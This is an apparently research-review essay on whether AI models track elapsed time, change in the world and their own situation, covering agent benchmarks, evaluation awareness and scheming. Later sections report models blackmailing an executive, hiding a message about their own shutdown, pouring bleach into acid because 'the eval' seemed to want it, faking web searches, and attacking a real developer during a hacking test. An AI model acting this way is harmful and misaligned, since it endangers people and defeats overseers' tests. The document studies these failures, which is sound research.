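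The evidence best fits a combination of the first and third explanations. The model starts from a date near its cutoff, makes almost no allowance for the time since, and then treats claims about the date with a suspicion that its fine-tuning responses have encouraged. A direct test would tell models that the year is one, three or 40 years after their cutoff, or ten years before it, and vary whether the claim comes from a user, a system prompt or a search. A model that represents elapsed time should readily accept a date one or three years after its cutoff, doubt one 40 years after and reject one before it, whatever the source.

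### Working out the year without a clock

Most chatbots get the date from their system prompt or a tool. A model without either can still estimate the date, which is better than stating its cutoff year or declining to guess. To do this, it needs to estimate when its training text ended, how long its developer took to release it, and how long people have been using it.

Models tend to estimate their training cutoff too early. Pęzik and colleagues list 22 models whose developers had declared a single cutoff. When asked for their cutoff, 16 of the models gave an earlier date than their developers had, and six gave the same date. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, although OpenAI had declared July 2024. A test of what it knew about news events put the end of its reliable knowledge at September 2023. One likely reason for early estimates is that people keep writing about a year long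 after it ends, so a model's training text contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. In OLMo 2's training text, which ended in 2023, the most common year in phrases such as "In 2010" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. A model should therefore assume that its cutoff is somewhat later than it seems.

The same 22 models were released one to 14 months after their declared cutoffs, with a median gap of seven to eight months.

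Suppose, then, that a model's knowledge of events becomes thin after May 2025, and it puts its real cutoff at the end of August. Allowing seven months for release takes it to the end of March 2026. Suppose also that people use such a model for two years, and twice as much in the first year as in the second. The first year then accounts for two-thirds of all use, and nine of its 12 months fall in 2026:

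- P(2026) = 9/12 × 2/3 = 50%
- P(2027) = 3/12 × 2/3 + 9/12 × 1/3 = 42%
- P(2028) = 3/12 × 1/3 = 8%

Because release dates vary, a careful model would spread these figures out a little and leave some probability for late 2025. But 2025 would be a poor answer, even though it is the last year the model knows about. A good reply would be "Probably 2026 or 2027. My training text seems to end in 2025, and I have no clock, so tell me if you know the date." The model's estimates are well calibrated if the years it gives a 50% chance are correct about half the time. If the user replies that it is November 2026, the model has no reason to suspect a trick, since it already considered that year the most likely.

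A model's estimate of how much time has passed since its training should also affect its answers to questions that do not mention the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose knowledge ends in about October 2023, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, more lenient American standards and expressed no doubt that they were current. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its legal limit in February 2024. The model could not have known this, but it could have allowed for a year or two of unseen change and told the user to check for newer limits.

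## Do AI agents allow for change while they wait or work?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by searching the web, editing files or booking a table. A chatbot can only tell the user to check whether the lentils have boiled dry, whereas an agent connected to a kitchen sensor can check for itself. An agent also has more opportunities to go wrong, because a flight can sell out or a colleague can edit a file while the agent waits for a reply or works on something else.

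Most tests of agents could not detect this kind of mistake. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment in most earlier benchmarks changed only when the agent acted. In such an environment, an agent is always right to assume that nothing has happened since it last looked, and checking again wastes a step.

### The same question after three seconds or three hours

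*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of whether an agent decides to look again. In each conversation, the agent uses a tool to find or do something for a user. The user later asks a question, which the agent can answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again.

The researchers wrote examples for 76 subjects, had GPT-4o generate more, and kept 1,864 conversations. They made three versions of each, with the same words but a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The length of the gap depended on how fast the subject tends to change. These are the averages:

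| Subject | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly (an airline's baggage rules) | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes now and then (free hotel rooms) | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes constantly (stock market orders) | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people rated each version, choosing between answering directly (0 points), leaning towards a direct answer (1), leaning towards the tool (2) and calling the tool (3). The researchers kept only versions with an average below 0.5, which they counted as a clear preference for answering directly, or above 2.5, a clear preference for the tool. This left 3,016 of the 5,592 versions, all of them cases on which people largely agree. The test measures whether a model's choices match people's judgements about whether old information is still good enough. It does not measure whether the information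 had really changed, because the conversations are invented.

The main measure, the normalised alignment rate, averages a model's success on the two kinds of case:

rate = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of cases in which people wanted the tool and the model called it, and FN is the number in which they wanted the tool but the model did not call it. TN is the number of cases in which people wanted a direct answer and the model gave one, and FP is the number in which they wanted a direct answer but the model called the tool.

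Suppose people want the tool in 40 cases out of 100 and a direct answer in the other 60. An agent that always calls the tool gets all of the 40 right and none of the 60, so it scores ½ × (40/40 + 0/60) = 50%. An agent that never calls the tool also scores 50%, although it agrees with people in 60 cases. To do better, an agent has to distinguish between the two kinds of case. If it calls the tool in 30 of the 40 and answers directly in 36 of the 60, it scores ½ × (30/40 + 36/60) = 67.5%.

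None of the 18 models that Cheng and colleagues tested did that well. The best scored just above 55% without timestamps, which are the only sign of how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none passed 65%. A score of 65% means that a model called the tool only 30 percentage points more often when people wanted it to than when they did not. Timestamps made most models call tools more often whether or not people wanted them to, which barely raises the score.

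Models also called tools more often in conversations with more messages, even among conversations with gaps of about the same length. They may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for time.

A line in the system prompt telling models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. The researchers used 50 of the subjects to train five open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to prefer the responses that people had preferred. All five improved greatly on the other 26 subjects, so they had learned something general about when information goes out of date. Ordinary training had evidently not taught them this, though the models are from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may have learned it.

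### Three reasons for relying on old information

An agent may rely on old information because its input doesn't include the time. Or it may be given the time but not expect anything to have changed, or expect a change but fail to act on it. A timestamp would fix only the first problem, so it matters which one the agent has.

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) tests whether a model can use a separate signal for elapsed time. Each question describes a situation, states how long it lasts, and has four possible answers. For example, a saved copy of some data might be valid for an hour, and the model has to decide whether to reuse it or fetch a new one. The answer depends on how much time has passed, which is not in the question. The researchers fed the elapsed seconds into the network's activations rather than the text, and trained small additions to Qwen2.5-3B to use this signal.

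| Model | Time it received | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the hidden signal | Correct | 93% |
| Trained with the hidden signal | Zero | 55% |
| Trained with the hidden signal | Taken from another question | 33% |
| Trained without any time information | None | 55% |
| Trained with the time in the text | Correct | 99% |
| Untrained | None | 37% |
| Untrained | Correct, in the text | 37% |

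Removing only the clock reduced the score from 93% to 55%. When given the time from another question, the model usually chose the action that would have been right for that time, so it was using the time it was given and not just reacting to a missing clock. The untrained model gained nothing from reading the correct time (last two rows), so a clock alone is not enough. But this model is small and old, and the questions state how long each thing lasts. In a real kitchen, where durations aren't given, a model would also need to know how quickly a pot boils dry.

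Agents also lack a sense of how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), researchers asked models to compare the durations of paired tasks in which the more complex-looking one did not necessarily take longer, and the models did no better than chance. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) kept the terms of a negotiation constant and varied only what the agents were told about the time. Telling them at every turn how much time remained changed the outcomes, which suggests that they had not been tracking it themselves.

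A variation on TicToc comes closest to isolating the lack of an expectation of change. Cheng and colleagues wrote the elapsed time beside each message, as in "2 minutes passed", so that models did not have to compare timestamps. Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four points, so the subtraction was not the obstacle. Timestamps appeared in the written reasoning of Qwen3 models less than 4% of the time, and words related to time appeared at most 16% of the time.

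These models sometimes reasoned towards one decision and then did the opposite. Among those with at least 8 billion weights, this mismatch explained less than 8% of the unnecessary tool calls and less than 1% of the missed ones. In most cases, then, the reasoning does not seem to have included the elapsed time. The evidence is not conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out things that affect the answer.

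*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. In March, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's saved notes include instructions to fast and bring certain documents. The user later returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. If the user asks the day before the check-up, the agent should help them prepare. A month after the check-up, the same advice makes no sense, though the agent cannot know whether the user went. The researchers kept the conversation fixed, changed the date, and gave five models a clock they could consult. The four models that showed their reasoning could compare dates almost perfectly when asked to.

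In conditions where the current date was available, the four models gave 346 answers after the appointment date. The reasoning in 342 of these stated that the date had passed, but 116 of those 342 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May had passed, then told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

A short note with the current date, the date of the appointment, and a statement that the appointment had passed reduced the cases in which models treated it as upcoming from 73 of 123 to none. Adding only the current date to the user's message reduced the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 cases. When models showed their reasoning, it usually already contained everything in the note, so the note probably helped by making it harder to ignore that the appointment had passed when they wrote the answer.

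The set-up may have encouraged the mistake, because the notes also contained a plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day. Su and colleagues suggest that models took "tonight" to mean the evening of the new question. Two models produced 111 of the 116 contradictory answers, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84. After receiving the note, models often overcorrected. About half of their answers contained words associated with completion, though nothing in the records showed that the user had attended. Some of those answers were hedged, so the true share of unfounded assumptions is probably lower.

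### Environments that move by themselves

In TicToc and the check-up experiment, time jumps forward between two messages. In Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, time passes while the agent works, including while the model generates text. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Messages arrive and appointments change whether or not the agent acts. In one of the 1,120 scenarios, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

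GPT-5 did best overall, completing 42% of scenarios when set to reason at length. But it completed none of the scenarios that depend on timing, and the best model on those, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed only 8.5%. Froger and colleagues then repeated these scenarios with the clock stopped while the model generated text. GPT-5's score rose from zero to 34%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8% to 27%. Much of the failure was therefore due to slowness. An agent may understand a three-minute deadline and still miss it because it spends four minutes reasoning.

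Gaia2 also tests whether agents adapt to changes. For example, a friend who has agreed to view a property may suggest another time, and the agent should then update the calendar. The best score on these scenarios was 42%. However, the simulated phone notifies the agent of important events, so the agent rarely has to suspect that something has changed without being told.

Agents get less help in a simulated smart home. In *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), temperature, humidity and light change every tenth of a second, depending on which appliances are running. A user might ask the agent to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The agent has to find out how long the dishwasher will take and schedule the command. The scheduling tool confirms that it received the command, but does not report whether the command later works. GPT-5.1, the best of 18 models, carried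 out 86% of feasible direct commands and between 56% and 72% of feasible scheduling requests, depending on the type.

The agent rarely discovered for itself that a scheduled command had failed, though it could often repair the failure once told. When the researchers told it to review its plan and check the home afterwards, it corrected at most 18.5% of its failures on tasks in which one action had to follow the end of an appliance's cycle, and none on tasks that coordinated two appliances. When the system instead reported the failure immediately, the agent recovered in 55% to 67% of cases.

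Newer models do better on these household tasks but still struggle with timing. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an adapted version of SimuHome in a benchmark of 11 kinds of task involving appliances, cameras, laboratory instruments and robot arms, many of them simulated. GPT-6 Astra averaged 99% on the household tasks with one set of control software and 92% with another. But on the 15 tasks with explicit timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, meeting every requirement in 10 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in eight. The difference between the models means little with so few tasks, but all three often scheduled an action and then failed to produce the required state in time.

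Some of the clearest failures of this kind involved Lego bricks that moved after a simulated robot had placed them. In one case, GPT-6 corrected for a drift of about 4 millimetres, then kept using the same estimate as the drift continued. In another, the structure moved 21 millimetres, but the model treated this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. Opus 5 reported that it had recovered from a displacement of about 7 centimetres, then planned to place the next brick where the support had been. In each case the model had evidence of movement but updated its estimate of the bricks' positions at most once, then treated that estimate as permanent. In one of the successes, a brick fell off the platform and GPT-6 retrieved it before continuing.

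### Results that arrive while the agent works

Large tasks add another source of change, because an agent can hand parts of the work to other agents, called subagents, and keep working while they run. Suppose one subagent reports that a program has passed its tests, and another then changes the program. The report was true when it was written, but it no longer describes the current program. The main agent gets no message that the report is out of date, so it has to infer that the tests need repeating.

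Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, tested this with 200 tasks in eight types of situation. Their software controls when each subagent's result reaches the main agent, so that it arrives after the work it might affect. Each response then receives a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (process + outcome) / 2

The process score averages up to four requirements: making the necessary changes, keeping work that is still valid, avoiding forbidden changes and repeating the right checks. In one task, GPT-5.6 Terra revised a research proposal to include late requirements and kept its original goals, but did not properly check the revision. The task had no forbidden changes, so the process score averaged the other three requirements: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, which gave an outcome score of 1 and a total of 83.

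Most responses were much worse. The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19, for Gemini 3 Flash, to 45, for Claude Sonnet 5. To measure how much the new result affected the scores, the researchers also scored what three of the agents would have done without seeing it. These continuations scored between 4 and 16, while their real responses scored between 19 and 40. Prepared solutions scored at least 96. The agents were therefore reacting to the new result, but usually not well enough.

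The lowest average, 8.6, was for duplicate reports, such as a second message that the same work is complete. The right response is to change nothing, so an agent that starts again whenever a report arrives does badly, just as an agent that always calls the tool does badly on TicToc. Telling agents to rebuild the remaining plan after every result raised scores by only about three points for the three agents tested. Some scores were low simply because an agent that finished before the result arrived received zero.

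All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). The subagents ran separately in the two conditions and could produce different work, so timing may not explain all of this small gap.

These results seem to conflict with *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, September 2026), which found that existing Qwen models could handle new inputs while reasoning, without special training. The study's software, AsyncLLM, runs several copies of a model at once and lets them read one another's memory. One copy might examine each new frame of a football match for anything worth describing, while another reasons about what has happened so far.

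On two video benchmarks, this arrangement did better than Mage-VL, a model trained specifically for streaming video. In the video game Doom, it reacted much faster than the same model did when it had to finish reasoning before every move. When it monitored computer logs for problems such as memory leaks, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it identified 56% of 34 problems correctly. An agent that read the whole log before answering identified 62%, but needed more than twice as many runs of the network. Without an instruction to ignore unrelated problems, the model monitoring the logs fell behind and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

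The two studies set the models different problems. AsyncLLM delivers each change to the model as it happens, and in one experiment with pictures it also added a notice that the input had changed. The software determines when the model receives new input, so the model doesn't need to expect changes. In Async-RBench, new information also arrives, but the agent has to recognise which of its earlier beliefs are now false. A model could be good at noticing a new frame of video and still trust a test report that is an hour out of date.

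Neither study tests what an agent does when no notification tells it of a change. A Gaia2 scenario could test this by having a restaurant close early, without a notification, after the agent has checked its opening hours. The agent would have a clock and a way to check again. Researchers could vary the length of the wait, as in TicToc, and stop the clock while the agent reasons so that slow reasoning isn't penalized. If the agent sent the user to the closed restaurant, its written reasoning would help show whether it had considered that the restaurant might have closed.

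## How does representing the outside world bear on situational awareness?

An agent that plans for the possibility that a restaurant will close early expects the world to change without it. Situational awareness also requires the agent to place itself in that world, by knowing what it is, who is using it and what effects its messages have after it sends them. A model could know some of this, but not all, without representing anything beyond its context.

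### Facts about the model and facts about its surroundings

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose questions several later benchmarks reuse. It has 16 tasks and over 12,000 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the documentation for a public version of the test. That version covers SAD-mini, a set of 2,904 multiple-choice questions. The table shows Inspect Evals' results on these questions for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024.

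| What the questions are about | Number of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| How the model differs from a person | 1,200 | 95% |
| Language models in general | 249 | 86% |
| What the model can influence | 255 | 84% |
| The stage of development at which the model would meet a given text | 800 | 47% |
| Whether a text comes from a test or from ordinary use | 400 | 52% |

A model can learn the answers to the questions in the first two rows the same way it learns facts about whales. It can know that it is a neural network without a body and still represent nothing outside the text. The last two rows concern where a text came from and who will use the answer. Guessing would give 25% on the questions about stages and 50% on those about tests, so Claude 3 Opus knew a good deal about itself but very little about who was reading.

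Newer models have done better. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* page gives SAD-mini scores of 59% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model it lists. To average 85%, Claude Opus 4.5 must have scored at least 62% on the last two kinds of question, even if it answered everything else correctly. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused some of SAD's questions to test 18 models, most from 2025, and gave part of the test to 36 people. The median model beat the people on only one of the compared abilities, judging the stage.

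A model may still get the right answer from surface features of the text. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions about tests and ordinary use without changing their meaning. Even the mildest rewording made 13 of 36 open models significantly less accurate.

SAD-mini also hardly covers when the model is running or what happens afterwards. One of its longer prompts gives the year as 2024. When Inspect Evals changed this to 2025, the scores of two GPT-5 models moved by less than half a percentage point. Older accounts of situational awareness, which psychologists developed for people such as pilots, emphasized the future more. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) describes them as a loop of perception, comprehension and projection (working out what will happen next).

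Unlike SAD-mini, Google DeepMind's account includes seeking new information, as an agent does when it checks whether the restaurant is still open. But the company's own tests of situational awareness are narrow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the models' failures on those tests are only weak evidence that they lack the ability, because a model could also fail by using tools poorly or not persisting.

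### What it takes to plan for later

Suppose a model recommends a gentle heat because the user will be serving the lentils to guests tomorrow. If that really is the reason, the model is planning for an effect after the conversation. An argument in four steps connects this kind of planning with the representation of an outside world:

- To plan for an effect after a conversation is to choose an action because of what it will cause later.
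- To choose for that reason, a system has to represent the later effect and represent it as depending on the action.
- A system that represents nothing after the conversation therefore cannot plan for effects there.
- A system that does represent such effects may or may not care about them, in the sense that they may or may not influence what it chooses.

Under this argument, an action can have useful later effects without involving planning. A young squirrel buries nuts before it has seen a winter. Similarly, a model might tell every user to check the pot because people rated such replies highly, and this advice would prevent fires even if the model did not represent any.

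Predicting an outcome is also different from caring about it. A forecaster can predict a storm without trying to cause or prevent it, and a model can predict that the guests will dislike burnt lentils without this affecting its advice. Training on text prediction rewards the model for getting the guests' reaction right, but something else has to make the model use that prediction when choosing what to advise.

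Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming AIs depends on this distinction. A schemer is a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. He argues that scheming requires both situational awareness and a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period whose results training directly rewards or penalises. An episode can continue after the conversation ends. For example, the dinner is part of the episode if developers reward a reply according to how the dinner turned out. If they use only the user's rating at the end of the chat, the dinner falls outside the episode, and a model that cares about it has a beyond-episode goal, though a harmless one.

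Carlsmith sees reasons for and against expecting models to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. Goals don't have a time limit by default, so a model that learns to want something during an episode may well want it afterwards too. But training penalises a model that gives up reward now for something it wants later. He puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it. Representing what happens after the episode makes scheming possible, but it doesn't give the model a goal that extends that far.

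### Plans copied from stories

Training text contains many long-term plans, including those of fictional AIs that deceive their makers. A model could write that it will behave until its release because AIs in such stories do. According to this objection, the plan is evidence that the model knows the genre but not evidence about its goals.

Some models reason in this way. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a scenario in which Gemini plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. In one run, Gemini called this a classic set-up for blackmail and decided to go along with it. It was planning for a future in the described world. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers indirect support. In GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features related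 to flattery increased how often the model noticed tests by about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did. What looks like scheming might therefore be partly an attempt to give researchers what they seem to want.

The objection has limits, because an agent with real tools does damage even if it is only copying a schemer's plan. Still, some changes to the situation should affect copied and real plans differently. If an action would no longer work, a model pursuing the outcome should become less likely to take it, while a model following a story may take it anyway as long as it fits the scene.

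*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the scenarios. Over more than 600,000 runs, whether the forbidden action would achieve its purpose had little effect. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, had much more. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' behavior, and that the models may have been responding to the more striking parts of the story.

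They add that the models may not have noticed whether the action would work, since the scenarios often conveyed this subtly. But in three Claude models, whether the action would work changed how often they mentioned being tested, about as much as goal conflicts did. Those models do seem to have registered it. If so, knowing the consequences made little difference to what they did.

### Judging whether a conversation is a test

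The same request about a laboratory fridge could come from a technician who has a fridge or from a researcher who is simulating one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, is a judgement about which of these situations exists outside the context. The wording of the request provides clues, but judging well also depends on how common tests are, which the context does not reveal.

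Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, provide figures that show why this matters. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test correctly, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Now suppose, to invent a number, that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.2 would correctly label about 99 of the 100 tests, and would wrongly label about 5,375 of the 99,900 real conversations:

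P(test | labelled a test) = 99 / (99 + 5,375) ≈ 1.8%

A model this good at spotting tests would be wrong about 98% of the time if it treated every suspicious conversation as a test. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions. Nayan and colleagues tested how much open models depend on such signs, using prompts that varied format and purpose independently. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68 on ordinary transcripts but 0.51 on these prompts, because it treated nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. Gemini makes a similar error when it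 takes a correct date as a sign of a simulation, since it mistakes an unfamiliar feature of the context for a fact about who wrote it.

### Models that mention a test

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used the original version of the blackmail scenario and told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested.

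*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found a smaller difference of the same kind. Alt gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one scene, a colleague asks the model to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but the fridge is for reagents and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. In four of the six settings, the model gives a single answer about what to do. In the other two, it issues one command at a time and sees the result before issuing the next. Early versions made models suspicious, so Alt put one or two innocent tasks before each hazardous one.

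Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% where it did not. The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such suspicion, and the GPT models' reasoning was visible too rarely to tell.

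A model that suspects a scene is artificial does not always behave better. The Google DeepMind post groups Gemini's runs from three sets of scenarios by what the model thought was going on. Gemini took fewer unethical actions than usual when it thought it was in a safety test or a trap, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation without consequences. In all four cases Gemini recognised that the scene was artificial, but it had different ideas about who was behind it and what they wanted.

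In one SayDo episode, DeepSeek suspected it was in a simulated evaluation and considered that the right response might be to refuse. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

### Why the comparisons do not establish a cause

A crude scene might prompt a model to mention a test, and also to refuse because the danger is obvious. Or the model might first lean towards refusing and then mention a test as part of its explanation. In both cases, suspicion would correlate with good behaviour without causing it.

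A further problem is that SayDo's comparison appears to combine all the settings. DeepSeek suspected tests more often when it gave single answers, and it was also much safer there. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 2% in the simplest chat setting to 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. The invented numbers below describe a model whose suspicion has no effect.

| Setting | Unsafe when suspecting a test | Unsafe when not suspecting one |
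|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 32 of 160 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Closed loop | 13 of 20 (65%) | 117 of 180 (65%) |
| Both together | 45 of 180 (25%) | 165 of 420 (39%) |

Suspicion makes no difference within either setting, but the totals differ almost exactly as DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek's suspicion may still have had an effect, but we cannot separate it from the effect of the setting using only the combined figures.

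### Experiments that change what the model is told

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the model's suspicion of being tested themselves. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to the prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell sharply. The added sentence clearly caused the change, but it also draws attention to the model's behaviour, which could make a model more careful whatever it believes about the sender.

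Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If models were safer because they believed they were being tested, calling the situation real should have raised compliance. Both framings may instead lower compliance by reminding the model that someone outside the conversation will read its answer or feel its effects. Most of the changes in individual models were not statistically significant, so the averages do not describe every model.

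### Experiments that change the model's activations

Researchers can steer a model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models towards a pattern typical of tests made them mention testing more often. This is good evidence that an internal state can cause a model to mention testing. It is harder to establish whether the state or the mention also makes the model behave more safely, because the same steering may affect refusal directly.

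Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They looked for the neurons (single values in the network's activations) that differed most between sentences where the model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning. When they held the top 5,000 at their usual values, the mentions almost disappeared. As they held more neurons fixed, the model refused fewer harmful requests.

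That does not prove that suspicion causes refusal, because refusals also fell on questions for which the model had never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

The researchers then ran a version that held the same neurons fixed but preserved the part of their output that pushes the model towards refusing. If A is the refusal rate without any intervention, B the rate with the full intervention and C the rate when they preserved that part, the total change is

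B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The first bracket, the neurons' direct effect on refusal, accounted for 48% to 57% of the decrease. The second covers everything else, which Feng and colleagues divided by whether the model had originally mentioned a test. Runs that had mentioned one contributed only 4% to 10% of the total decrease, which could be zero given the uncertainty. The other 39% to 47% came from runs that had not, and could reflect suspicion that the model never put into words or some unrelated change inside the network.

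Writing "this may be a test" had little effect on whether this one model refused. An unstated judgement about its surroundings might have had a considerable effect, and the experiment only sets an upper limit on that effect. The blackmail and SayDo figures are even weaker evidence because they depend entirely on what models wrote.

### Tests made from real conversations

If a test contains exactly the text that a real user would have sent, the model cannot tell the difference. Williams and colleagues used this to test new models on users' conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply, which graders checked for misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

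GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at similar rates in these simulated conversations and in real ones, differing by at most a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. But in traditional tests of whether models would scheme or cheat, it explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the kind of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

The simulation also helped forecast misbehaviour. For kinds whose frequency later changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. Among the kinds that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2.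 A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the simulation.

Agents are harder to test in this way, because their tools act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' replies. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated run side by side, and at first it picked the simulated run as the real one in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The simulation became convincing once it reproduced the state of the outside world at the time of the original conversation.

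### More careful, and better at spotting tests

Representing the outside world better should make a model more careful. Before pouring the bleach, DeepSeek correctly reasoned that the mixture would give off chlorine gas, and planned to mention this in its final report. In a real laboratory, the operator would be breathing the gas before the report arrived. A model that represented the operator as standing near the beaker during the experiment would have a reason to stop before pouring. The same holds for a chatbot that represents its user as about to act on its answer.

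The knowledge that supports this care also helps a model recognise tests. A model can draw on facts about how companies use models, how researchers write scenarios and what real offices are like to work out who will read its reply. Training may also make models more likely to suspect a test, as a side effect. Feng and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They suggest that a model learning to earn rewards may also learn to anticipate its graders.

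Which effect matters more depends on what the model does with its judgement. For a model that cares about the people its actions might affect, the 1.8% in the earlier example is a reason for care even in suspicious-looking conversations, because nearly all of them are real. A model that behaves well only under observation would use the same knowledge to look for the few that are tests. Both would do well on a traditional test that they recognised. Keeping models ignorant of their surroundings would make the second kind easier to catch, but would also deprive the first kind of information it needs about the operator beside the beaker. Tests built from real conversations avoid that trade-off, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

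## Do models reason about consequences for people outside the task?

DeepSeek's laboratory was simulated, so no real person was near the beaker, but in July 2026 agents in another evaluation took actions that reached real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of its 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a software developer who had no connection with the exercise. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them.

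UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The set-up made the mistake easier because it connected an invented network to the real world. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. In August, AISI's researchers still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

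To act well in this position, a model has to represent the developer as someone who exists outside the exercise and whom the attack would harm. That representation also has to affect what the model does.

### The same summary, two requests

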